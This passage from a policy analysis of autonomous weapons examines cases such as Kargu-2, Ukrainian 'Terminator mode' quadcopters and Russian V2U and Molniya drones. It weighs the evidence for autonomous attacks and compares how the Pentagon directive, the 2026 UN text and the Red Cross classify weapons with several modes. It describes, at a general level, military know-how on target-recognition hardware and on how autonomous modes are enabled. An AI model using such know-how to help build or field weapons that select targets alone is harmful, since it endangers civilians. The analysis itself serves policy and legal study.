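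| A powerful processor in the wreckage | The drone could run recognition software | Which software it ran |
| No antenna or modem | Nobody could steer the drone or stop it by radio | Whether it searched for a target or flew to preset coordinates |
| Readable code with a list of target types | The maker meant the drone to recognise those objects | What the program did on a particular flight |

No single piece of evidence establishes an autonomous mode. The evidence is strong when investigators find a drone that has no link to an operator but carries a camera, a processor and code that connects target recognition to an attack.

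### Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021, a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya appeared to report that autonomous weapons had hunted people. The panel wrote that in 2020, drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, along with their supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter with a warhead, made by the Turkish company STM. According to the panel, users had programmed such weapons to attack without a data connection to the operator.

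STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, rejected this in June 2021, telling Nikkei Asia that Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had advertised that the drone could operate autonomously, but in a brochure that can mean flying a route or following a chosen vehicle.

The panel's wording does not establish whether a Kargu-2 attacked autonomously. The word "or" means that ordinary remotely piloted drones may have made any given attack, and "remotely engaged" is an odd description of an attack with no operator. In this passage, the panel gives no date or place for an autonomous strike by a Kargu-2 and does not state that one killed anybody. It published no flight data or software that would show which mode a crew had used. The mode hardly mattered for the panel's main task, which was to trace weapons that had entered Libya illegally.

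Güleryüz's denial is not conclusive either. STM had a commercial reason to deny building a weapon that selected human targets on its own, and a company cannot know how every customer sets up its product. The report makes it likely that Kargu-2 was used in the fighting in Libya. An autonomous attack remains possible but unproved, and the panel never claimed that one killed anyone, although many later retellings say that an autonomous attack took place and caused a death.

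### The Ukrainian "Terminator mode"

In the Ukrainian case, unlike the Libyan one, someone in the industry has described the autonomous attack and presented it as deliberate. In June 2026, New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024, with a "Terminator mode" that searched for targets and attacked them. The drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said.

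The autonomous mode seems to have started in flight. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes quadcopters programmed to fly to the front and activate the mode there. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the drones cut their communications link, which implies that they had one at first. If so, this is a real engagement mode on a drone that a person could otherwise have flown. A person chose the area and the moment of launch but took no part after the drone switched modes.

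Nobody watched the attacks through the drones' cameras. The Ukrainians later sent piloted drones to look at the area and found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reported this as two Russian soldiers killed. The bodies don't establish that the quadcopters killed the men, because this part of the front was heavily contested and other weapons could have killed them before or after the quadcopters arrived. A comparison of images from just before and just after the test would help, but none is public.

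Kokhanovskyy's position also affects how far his account can be trusted. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, a Hungarian report on the interview, notes that his present company took no part in the test, although he said he had first-hand information about it. He sells drones, and a story about unstoppable ones is good publicity. But the story was also awkward for Ukraine, whose government has not confirmed the test and officially says it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Because he spoke at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, he had some reason to keep quiet if no test had taken place.

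These five accounts all depend on the same interview, so they do not corroborate each other. The test probably took place in some form, but the evidence that it killed anyone is one man's account of what was inferred from bodies.

Even by Kokhanovskyy's account, the drones did not perform especially well. If one drone hit each soldier and one hit the truck, the other seven hit nothing that the inspection found. InternetUA points out that nobody has compared the drones with human pilots, and that sending them to attack anything in an area risks killing friendly troops or civilians. A rule to attack everything simplifies the software, which doesn't have to tell a Russian truck from a Ukrainian one. But the people who draw the area must then ensure, by themselves alone, that it contains only enemy soldiers, none of them wounded or surrendering.

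That may help explain why the mission was reportedly a one-off. In the same coverage, a Ukrainian commander said that his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems and that people always made the key decisions. But in July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been dismissed as defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently.

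Small Wars Journal writes that the 2024 test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal weapons against people in combat. The Libyan report was public five years earlier, so the test would not be the first reported use, but it could still be the first time such weapons killed people in combat.

### V2U and the missing modem

Wreckage of a Russian drone called V2U provides evidence that does not depend on its maker or its users. One version carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and has a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, which could have connected them to an operator. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication.

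CSIS concludes from V2U's missing modem and onboard equipment that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. The missing modem alone would not justify this conclusion, since a drone can also fly to preset coordinates without a link. V2U carries a camera and a Jetson Orin, a more powerful Nvidia module than Lancet's, and it reportedly runs YOLOv5, an openly available program that finds objects in images. CSIS says that V2U recognises vehicles, buildings and human activity by contrast, shape and motion but does not classify them by meaning. This is puzzling because YOLOv5 normally gives each object a class label. Whoever trained the program would have chosen the classes, and a list of them would be the most useful information to publish.

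In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS takes this as a sign that the drones chose the target as a group, but the attack is weaker evidence than CSIS suggests. V2Us that were recovered one and two months later still had modems, so an operator may have seen the vehicles on video and redirected the drones. It would have been much harder to explain the same flight that way in November.

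V2Us also appear to coordinate without radio. Groups of six or seven fly in formation, and CSIS suggests that each drone recognises the others by markings painted on their wings, though it accepts that nobody has confirmed this. Flying in formation is little evidence of how the drones select targets, because they could keep together by sight and still dive on coordinates that a person had entered.

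A reconnaissance version carries extra batteries in place of the warhead and lands by parachute. As with the Albatross, similar equipment can be used on a drone that doesn't attack anything. The armed version has no link to an operator, so nobody can approve or stop an attack by radio once it is in the air. It is still unclear whether it attacks vehicles in general or only something near a point that the crew entered.

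### The Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer's New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) reported the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. According to them, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that particular station and then pick its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks.

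The drone never reached the propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) explains that it failed to get around a nearby building and blew up against a wall. Headlines about a drone that killed people by AI are therefore slightly misleading, because nothing suggests that the software took Bubynets for a target. People decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and the guidance system's failure to avoid a wall spread the danger to the street outside. A successful attack might well have killed more people, since it would have set off the propane.

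The evidence for autonomy is the strongest in any of these cases because several kinds of it agree:

- The recovered drones of this type had cameras but no antennas, so no operator could have steered them by radio.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of the six was transmitting.
- Investigators found a Jetson Orin module in the wreckage. Reporters photographed the modules in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were.
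- The data on the module was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said that it included images of the terrain, for navigation, and code that showed which kinds of object the drone was meant to recognise and attack.

Only the recognition code indicates that the Molniya was supposed to select an object on arrival. Stored terrain images would help any drone reach a preset point without satellite navigation, and the module alone proves little. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, where it could have several uses. Investigators were lucky to be able to read the code. The earlier CSIS study describes how Ukrainian firms encrypt their drone software to stop the enemy copying it. If Russian engineers had done the same, investigators would have learned only that the drone had a camera and a processor but no radio.

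Outsiders cannot yet check that part, because Ukrainian officials read the code and described it, but neither they nor The New York Times has published it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the article shows wreckage only from similar drones, not from the one that killed the three people, although investigators did examine debris from the fatal strike, according to Kramer. No one can tell from a drone that crashed early whether its software had already picked an object. "Most likely propane tanks" is an inference from the code and the destination.

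These reasons justify some caution about the details, but they don't make a remotely piloted attack likely. A hidden operator would have needed a link that left no antenna and no detectable signal. Fibre-optic cable, the usual alternative to radio, would probably have left traces too. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and the articles in Meduza and The Insider mostly summarise the New York Times investigation, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

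Kateryna Bondar, who wrote both CSIS reports, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She had already written in her April report that Russia kept using V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Both statements can be true if those casualties were injuries, or if she thought the evidence about V2U was too weak to count as documentation. The second explanation is plausible given the doubts about the May 2025 attack.

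People left the drone less choice than "fully autonomous" suggests. They selected one site, and the software had to find a tank or a pump there. A Harpy crew leaves the munition much more choice when it sends it to search a whole area for radars. On the other hand, a radar signal is far more distinctive than a tank beside a building, and Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing these drones over an inhabited city since May. The drone expert Vadym Kushnikov told Kramer that Molniya's software had been trained in virtual reality to track objects. Simulated streets make training images easy to produce, but they may lack the clutter, smoke and odd angles of real ones.

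Molniya did not have the kind of selectable autonomous mode that Phalanx and Mini Harpy have. A standard Molniya has a radio link and an operator who locks onto the target. The ones in Zaporizhzhia had an added computer and no antennas, so nobody could have controlled them after launch. The choice between a human-controlled and an autonomous attack came before launch, when somebody assembled the drone and when a unit decided which kind to use.

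The module costs a few hundred dollars, about as much as the first complete Molniyas reportedly cost, while a Lancet costs around $50,000. In September 2025, Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets. The two kinds of Molniya would look much alike from the ground, so a person who saw one coming could not tell whether an operator was watching through its camera.

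## How law and policy classify a weapon with several modes

A weapon with selectable modes is harder to classify than a Molniya with no antenna, which nobody can control after launch. An Aegis ship in Semi-Auto doesn't fire until a sailor acts, but its crew can activate an Auto-Special rule within seconds. Whether the ship counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether one classifies it by what it can do, what its designers built it to do, or how it is operating when it fires.

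Under a capability test, the ship is an autonomous weapon all the time. A design test gives the same result, because Lockheed Martin built Auto-Special on purpose. Under a use test, the ship is autonomous only while it attacks under an Auto-Special rule.

Capability and design tests can also classify the same weapon differently. Suppose a firm sells a drone that follows whichever vehicle its operator marks on the screen. A unit then discovers that if the operator marks nothing, the drone locks onto the first vehicle its software recognises and dives on it. Nobody designed the drone to attack by itself, so it would still count as human-controlled under a design test, but under a capability test it would have counted as autonomous from the day it left the factory.

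Whichever of these labels a weapon carries and whichever mode it is in, the law of war holds an attack to the same rules. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The label still matters because it can bring extra duties, such as a special review before a military may field the weapon, and could one day bring the weapon under a treaty ban.

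### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. The Pentagon was still publishing the 2023 text in May 2025, but any later revision could change the details.

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended" to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

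The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, while that of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what it is intended to do, so a weapon could meet both. The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 groups weapons that have both kinds of mode with the autonomous ones. A weapon is exempt from review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously, so a navy can't avoid review by promising to keep the weapon in manual mode.

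Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), he writes that any weapon with an autonomous mode must now go through review, and gives Aegis and Patriot as examples of weapons with several modes. If he means senior review, his claim is too broad, because both systems usually qualify for a different exemption.

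The senior review takes place twice. Before formal development, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon. Before fielding, it must be approved again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. Scharre concludes from this requirement that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unlimited in time and geography.

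The exemption relevant to Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. These weapons may select only materiel, meaning equipment, as targets. A crewed fighter counts as materiel, so the exemption allows Auto-Special to fire at one.

The 2023 version widened the exemption. Under the old rules, people had to be in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The weapon can now protect a base from elsewhere, connected to it by a network. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre points out that this exemption doesn't require the attack to be urgent or overwhelming. By his reading, the Pentagon could put Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval.

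Both exemptions require supervision, which is defined by the weapon's design. Phalanx presumably qualifies because it has a hold-fire command, but its operator may be able to stop only the second burst. Whether that prevents "unacceptable" damage depends on what the first burst hits. The directive requires testing and operator training even for exempt weapons, which provides some protection against supervision that would not work in practice.

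It also has rules for weapons that change after approval. Commanders need senior approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings change substantially. Scharre calls this addition particularly consequential, and it would apply to a defensive system that somebody turned into an attacking one by changing its software.

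Some of the directive's testing rules concern modes directly. Testers must look for new "operating states" and test each new or revised one if the Pentagon's test office directs them to. They may have to retest the whole weapon if a change alters how it moves from one state to another. Operators must also have an interface that makes clear which actions they perform and which the system performs, a distinction that was unclear to the Patriot battalion that shot down an F/A-18 in 2003.

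Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of just one of the reviewing officials. According to a 2019 congressional research report quoted by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review created in 2012. Asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. The finding is old and has an innocent explanation, since most American weapons with autonomous modes are defensive and exempt. But it means there was no public example of how the reviewers treat a hard case.

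### When the link fails

The 2012 directive required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform to be designed so that, if it lost communications, it would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator hadn't already chosen. The 2023 version has no separate rule of this kind.

The directive's remaining provisions are more general. They count jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure" and require designers to reduce the risk that a failure leads to an unintended attack. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or request more input from the operator. If the communications link is down, the weapon can only end the engagement.

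A crew might give a drone a search area of 5 kilometres by 5 and a 30-minute limit, and set it to keep searching alone if the enemy jams it. The drone could stay within both limits and still choose a target that nobody has seen. The directive doesn't forbid this outright, but a drone meant to behave this way has an autonomous mode, and because it attacks instead of defending, it needs senior approval. The definition therefore largely makes up for the missing rule. It is less effective for a drone that was never meant to choose targets but might do so when the link drops. That case now depends on the general duty to minimise failures, which the directive defines as reducing them to an "acceptable" level.

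### The UN text of September 2026

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

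Paragraph 25 of the report describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by an operator, in a way that results in loss of life. The phrase "is capable of" decides how a weapon with several modes is classified. According to the United Nations transcript, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said a few hours before the adoption that the description doesn't depend on a system's intended purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to make it do so. A weapon with an autonomous mode therefore counts even when it is set to manual. His statement explains the text but isn't part of it, so a government could later dispute his interpretation.

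The capability test has an exception that is directly relevant to Brimstone. If people have chosen a specific target or a "specific group of targets", a weapon that then attacks it falls outside the description. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation that the personnel planning or carrying out the attack have identified. The exception doesn't apply if people choose only a category and the weapon selects which objects in that category to attack. This is close to the American distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

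The test is otherwise about capability, but the exception also makes it depend on use. What the crew knows and chooses can vary between attacks, and the same missile may be fired at a known formation in one and into a wood in another. The paragraph can therefore be read in two ways. In den Bosch's insistence on capability suggests that a missile capable of the second use always counts. A government that wanted to keep such a missile out of the rules would argue that the exception covers it whenever crews fire it at formations.

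Several countries objected to the exception for another reason. In the debate on 31 August, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland called it a loophole, because an operator's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon flies and the further it travels. Brazil had proposed wording to address this, and Germany, New Zealand and others were open to it. The objection is weak for Brimstone, because its flight is so short, but much stronger for a loitering munition that is assigned a "specific group" of vehicles and arrives an hour later, after other vehicles have taken their place.

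Bangladesh wanted the exception to cover a "group of specific targets" rather than a "specific group of targets", and other delegations credited the Red Cross with the same proposal. Under that wording, a person would have had to determine each target, so choosing a column of tanks and letting the missiles divide it up might no longer have been enough. According to In den Bosch, the negotiating group kept "specific group of targets".

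A capability test can also cover a great deal of equipment. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon system to be "functionally integrated", while the final text requires only that they operate "together". The earlier wording would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the missiles can be fired without it. In a network where different sensors find, confirm and attack a target on different days, it may be impossible to list the parts in advance. Sari thinks that radars and computers that are not weapons might then need the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires for new weapons. In den Bosch denied that the new wording changed the meaning. But the concern applies to Aegis ships, because they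 share tracks with aircraft and other vessels and, as Sari argues, nobody has decided where such a system ends.

The word "lethal" is less of a problem when classifying weapons with several modes. A further clause, which the chair described as part of one package with the definition, keeps a weapon in the category even if a particular attack kills nobody. Phalanx can kill a pilot, so it stays in the category when it shoots at a missile.

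### What the Geneva conference decided

The nonbinding report recommended that the treaty's review conference in November endorse the elements and decide how to continue. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the text as less than the talks had achieved but good enough to start negotiating a binding agreement.

The conference ended early on 21 November 2026. Its president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, said the member countries had agreed "to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference chose "elaborate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that talks will continue until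 2028.

AFP's headline describes an open path and Stanciuc's describes a delay. Both are fair, because the countries now have an instrument to work towards but haven't agreed that it will be legally binding. Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down". Thoni expects the work to separate weapons that the law of war already forbids from lawful ones that need rules. The mandate hasn't yet changed anything for a ship or missile with several settings.

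### The Red Cross and Austria

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also defines these weapons by capability. Under its definition, a person activates the weapon, which then attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, so the user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when, or where.

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked governments for a treaty banning two kinds of autonomous weapon, those whose effects people can't adequately predict and those designed or used to attack people. The ICRC would allow other weapons that meet the definition, but with limits on the kinds of target, the area, the duration, the number of attacks and the presence of civilians, and only if a person could step in and switch the weapon off. In 2026 its president and the UN secretary-general again called on governments to conclude negotiations.

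The proposal uses all three tests. Capability determines which weapons the treaty covers, the phrase "designed or used" determines what it bans, and most of the limits concern use. Such a treaty could allow Phalanx on ships at sea, since it targets missiles and aircraft and few civilians are nearby. It would ban DoDAAM's original sentry gun, which could fire at people automatically.

Austria also wants binding rules, but the United States and Russia have opposed a new binding agreement, arguing that existing law is sufficient. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". It argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the questions the experts had left open, and that separate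 national interpretations could undermine the law.

Austria also complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The document list kept by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, includes a revised draft dated 3 September, one day before the adoption. Late changes to a consensus text are normal, but they mean lawyers will have to interpret phrases such as "operating together" with little recorded discussion to guide them.

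Other governments accepted the September text with reservations. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how it keeps human control. Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 is made, stated for the record that references to human control don't require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a crew could satisfy the text by setting limits before launch, as a Harpy crew does.

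### The definitions applied

The directive binds only the American military, so the table classifies Brimstone and Mini Harpy as if the Pentagon were buying them. The classifications are based on the definitions and on how makers and officers have described the modes, and a government might defend a different classification.

| Weapon and setting | US directive | UN text | Red Cross definition | Who chose the target in this attack |
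|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Semi-Auto | Autonomous, because the system also has Auto-Special; exempt from senior review for local defence | Counts | Counts | The crew |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | Autonomous and operator-supervised; same exemption | Counts | Counts | The computer, under the captain's rule |
| Brimstone on radar, fired at a formation that the crew has identified | Semi-autonomous, if this is the only intended use of the radar mode | Unclear; the exception covers the formation, but the missile can also hunt for a type of vehicle | Probably counts, unless the crew chose each vehicle | The crew chose the group and the missile chose the vehicle |
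| Brimstone on radar, fired at an area where tanks may be | Autonomous; needs senior review | Counts | Counts | The missile |
| Mini Harpy, operator using the camera | Autonomous if it has the other mode; needs senior review | Counts if it has the other mode | Counts if it has the other mode | The operator |
| Mini Harpy, anti-radiation seeker choosing | Autonomous, and operator-supervised while the link works; needs senior review | Counts | Counts | The munition |

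A design test would agree with the UN text on Aegis and Mini Harpy, because the makers built the autonomous modes deliberately.

All the definitions classify Aegis as autonomous even in Semi-Auto, the mode in which a sailor must fire every missile. The label "autonomous weapon" need not imply criticism. The Pentagon uses it to determine which office must examine a weapon, and the exemption then spares Aegis most of the consequences.

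Brimstone could be classified differently under the American directive and the UN text. The American exemption depends on how the buyer intends to use the weapon, so the Pentagon could buy Brimstone, instruct crews to fire radar salvos only at formations they had located, and classify it as semi-autonomous. By In den Bosch's account of the UN text, a missile that can search an area for any tank would count as autonomous regardless of how the buyer intends to use it. The directive also doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides by laser throughout, which would exclude a laser-only Brimstone. But it does apply to guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", which includes a Brimstone with radar.

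Mini Harpy's classification may depend on which version is bought, because IAI sells autonomous operation as an option. Without that option, the Pentagon would be buying a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs no senior review. With it, the Pentagon would need approval from all the reviewing officials, even if it promised always to use the camera, because the exemptions cover defence and Mini Harpy is built to attack.

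### Regulating use

A practical argument for regulating use is that a ban on the capability would remove the automatic settings that crews need when several missiles arrive together. Most of the autonomous weapons in SIPRI's survey defend ships and bases, so few countries with navies would sign a treaty that imposed such a ban.

Human control also depends heavily on circumstances that no list of capabilities includes, such as whether a Harpy circles over open sea or a city. Rules on target types, area and duration address these circumstances directly.

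Those who prefer a capability test reply that defining a category by capability doesn't mean banning it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the September report superseded, defined the weapons by what they can do, then asked states to limit the targets, duration, area and number of attacks, and to make sure that people could deactivate the weapons in time. Phalanx would keep its automatic mode under such rules. I find no good answer to this reply for existing defences, because they need an exemption or a permissive rule, and a capability definition can include either.

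The reply is less successful against a second problem, that rules on use are hard to check. Films of strikes and official accounts seldom show which mode was used, so a government accused of breaking such a rule would hold nearly all the evidence.

### Regulating capability

A promise about how a weapon will be used lasts only as long as the crew or its commanders keep it, and a military under pressure can easily start using a mode it had kept switched off. The clearest example is Patriot, whose automatic mode went from forbidden to the default in 18 years. Because the mode had been in the system all along, the Army only had to change its orders. The RAF made a similar, smaller change when it fired a radar-guided Brimstone salvo in Libya. Neither decision broke a promise to another country, and both may have been right.

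Governments can also control a weapon's capabilities when they have time to deliberate, such as during a purchase, an export licence application or a legal review. They then don't have to trust each crew to leave an autonomous mode off.

The main objection to a capability test is that capability changes too. A software update can add an autonomous mode to a weapon that was sold without one, and the Molniyas that reached Zaporizhzhia differed from the standard kind by a module costing a few hundred dollars. An inspector would have to read the code and reread it after every update. Defenders of the test can answer that an update at least leaves something for a reviewer to examine, while a sailor flipping a switch does not. The directive's rule on modified weapons and the December draft's call for reviews of significant modifications both rely on this, but they work only if the military tells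 its reviewers about the change. The directive also lets the Pentagon waive the senior review when the need is urgent, which is when a commander is most likely to want the autonomous mode.

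## How much unused autonomy these weapons hold

How quickly a military can use a weapon's unused autonomous mode in a fight depends on how much work is needed to enable it. Phalanx and Lancet may both have latent autonomy, but Phalanx's is available at once because an operator only has to change a setting. Lancet's may be months or years away, since programmers might have to write new software, and the drone would then have to recognise vehicles well enough for crews to want to use it.

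### Settings, permissions, software and hardware

Four kinds of barrier can stand between a weapon and an attack that nobody has approved:

- a setting, which the crew can change in seconds at their own controls;
- a permission, such as a key, a password or a written order, which the crew needs before using a mode that is otherwise ready;
- new software or target data, for a weapon that already has the necessary sensors and computer;
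- new hardware, for a weapon that lacks a sensor or a processor.

The list orders the barriers roughly from quickest to slowest to remove, with exceptions. An Aegis captain with tested rules can give permission within seconds, so Aegis differs from Phalanx mainly in that the sailor at the console needs that permission. Hardware is sometimes easier to add than software, since a cheap module gave some Molniyas the computer they lacked, whereas reliable recognition software may take years to develop.

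The barriers to autonomous use can also differ by target for the same weapon. A crew can send Brimstone to search for tanks by selecting its radar mode, but a search for armed pickups might also need new target data if the missile's library lacks them. Phalanx needs only a change of setting to fire at missiles by itself, but to fire at small boats by itself it would need software that could tell an attack boat from a fishing boat.

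The table classifies each weapon by the barrier to autonomous attack that would take longest to remove against its usual targets. The last column rates the public evidence that the weapon could attack on its own once that barrier was gone.

| Barrier | Weapon | What would have to change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Phalanx on ships | An operator selects automatic | Very strong; the US Navy describes the mode |
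| Setting | Goalkeeper | An operator selects automatic | Strong |
| Setting | Patriot | The crew selects automatic for a type of threat | Very strong; it fired this way in 2003 |
| Setting | Brimstone with laser and radar | The crew selects radar and sets a search area | Strong for finding armour, weak for sparing civilian vehicles |
| Setting | Mini Harpy, if the buyer ordered the option | The crew or operator selects the autonomous mode | Moderate; it comes from the maker |
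| Setting | Ukrainian quadcopters of 2024 | The drone switches mode in flight | Weak; one man's account |
| Permission | Aegis | The captain activates an Auto-Special rule and an officer turns the key | Very strong |
| Permission | Land-based Phalanx | A person no longer has to clear the airspace for each attack | Moderate |
| Permission | Super aEgis II | The owner chooses another configuration | Moderate; it comes from the maker |
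| Software or data | Harop | Software selects targets in the video | Weak; sources disagree about whether some versions have such a mode already |
| Software or data | Lancet | A rule turns recognition into an attack | Weak, because nobody outside knows how well it recognises targets |
| Software or data | Kargu-2 | Possibly nothing, possibly new software | Weak and contradictory |
| Hardware | Standard Molniya | Builders add a processor and recognition software | Fairly strong; investigators found both in modified ones |
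| None | Harpy, the first Brimstone, later V2Us, modified Molniyas | Nothing; these select a target or an aim point after launch | Strong for Harpy and Brimstone, fairly strong for the drones |

Harpy, the most openly autonomous weapon in the table, has no unused autonomy because IAI advertises it only for autonomous use.

The safeguards that customers requested for Super aEgis II did not remove the gun's ability to fire on its own. According to SIPRI, DoDAAM revised the gun to offer three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop, and the company said that every user had chosen to keep a human in the loop. The customers therefore own guns with unused autonomous modes. It is unclear how easily they could enable those modes, because it isn't public whether a soldier, a commander or only DoDAAM can change the configuration. If a soldier can, enabling them only requires changing a setting,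 but if only the company can, the change may be closer to installing new software.

### How common such options are

The fullest count is from SIPRI's 2017 survey and is now dated. As of April 2017, its dataset held 381 military systems with some autonomous function, mostly from a dozen large arms-producing countries. Of these, 175 were weapons, 195 were unarmed, and the researchers could not establish whether the other 11 were armed. They looked for at least three independent sources on each system and graded the reliability of what they found.

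The 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting divide as follows:

| What the software could do | Systems |
|---|---|
| Attack without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
| Advise a person, who decided whether to attack | 50 |
| Advise a person, and possibly also attack alone | 31 |
| Find targets for others, on systems not known to be armed | 24 |

Leaving out the last row gives 130 armed systems. Between 38 and 62 per cent of them could attack without a person, depending on how many of the 31 unclear systems needed one. The range is wide even though the researchers had set out to establish this most basic fact about a weapon's autonomy.

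The figure of 49 is not a count of weapons with unused autonomy. It probably includes many of the survey's 17 active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and missiles just before they hit a tank. Designers automated every step from detection to firing in all 17, because no crew could approve a shot in time. However, SIPRI left guided munitions such as Brimstone out of the dataset, because mapping them would have required a separate study. The figure also counts types of weapon rather than individual weapons, and some types are widespread. Automatic air defences existed in 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one kind.

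SIPRI found only four loitering munitions in service that could attack on their own, all Israeli: Harpy, Harpy NG, Harop and the Orbiter 1K. The true number may be three, because there are doubts about whether Harop has an autonomous mode. Germany, Britain and the United States had all started work on such munitions and then cancelled it, partly because of technical problems and cost and partly because autonomous targeting was controversial.

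Later surveys are narrower but show the technology spreading. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) describes a growing number of producers in China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe, and reports that nearly every country with a substantial arms industry was putting autonomous functions into its weapons. It covers only ten systems, chosen as examples, so it can't show how widespread the trend is.

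The catalogue of 24 loitering munitions in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) is more useful for judging unused autonomy. Companies in ten countries had developed the munitions, and at least 16 countries had acquired some of them. All 24 seemed to have some form of automated navigation, and at least eight apparently also had software that recognised targets or objects. Makers advertised most of the 24 as needing a human in the loop, and most reportedly let the operator call off an attack.

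Those eight are the most likely to need only new software to attack on their own. They include the American Switchblade 300 and 600, the Turkish Kargu-2 and the Australian Drone40. DefendTex, which makes Drone40, has promised that its systems will never attack without a person's authorisation. That promise is compatible with the recognition software, but together they suggest that company policy may be an important part of what keeps a person in the loop.

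Bode and Watts conclude that the 24 loitering munitions they examined appear to have a latent ability to select and strike targets without further human involvement. That seems too broad, because some makers use "autonomous" for much more limited functions. WB Group, for instance, advertises a fully autonomous attack mode for its Warmate, but the mode follows a target that the operator has selected in the video. Bode and Watts also found references to artificial intelligence in Lancet, yet did not list it among the eight munitions with recognition software. They chose the 24 partly for their prominence and use in combat, so the one-third share with recognition software would be a poor estimate for loitering munitions in general.

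### When only software separates remote control from autonomy

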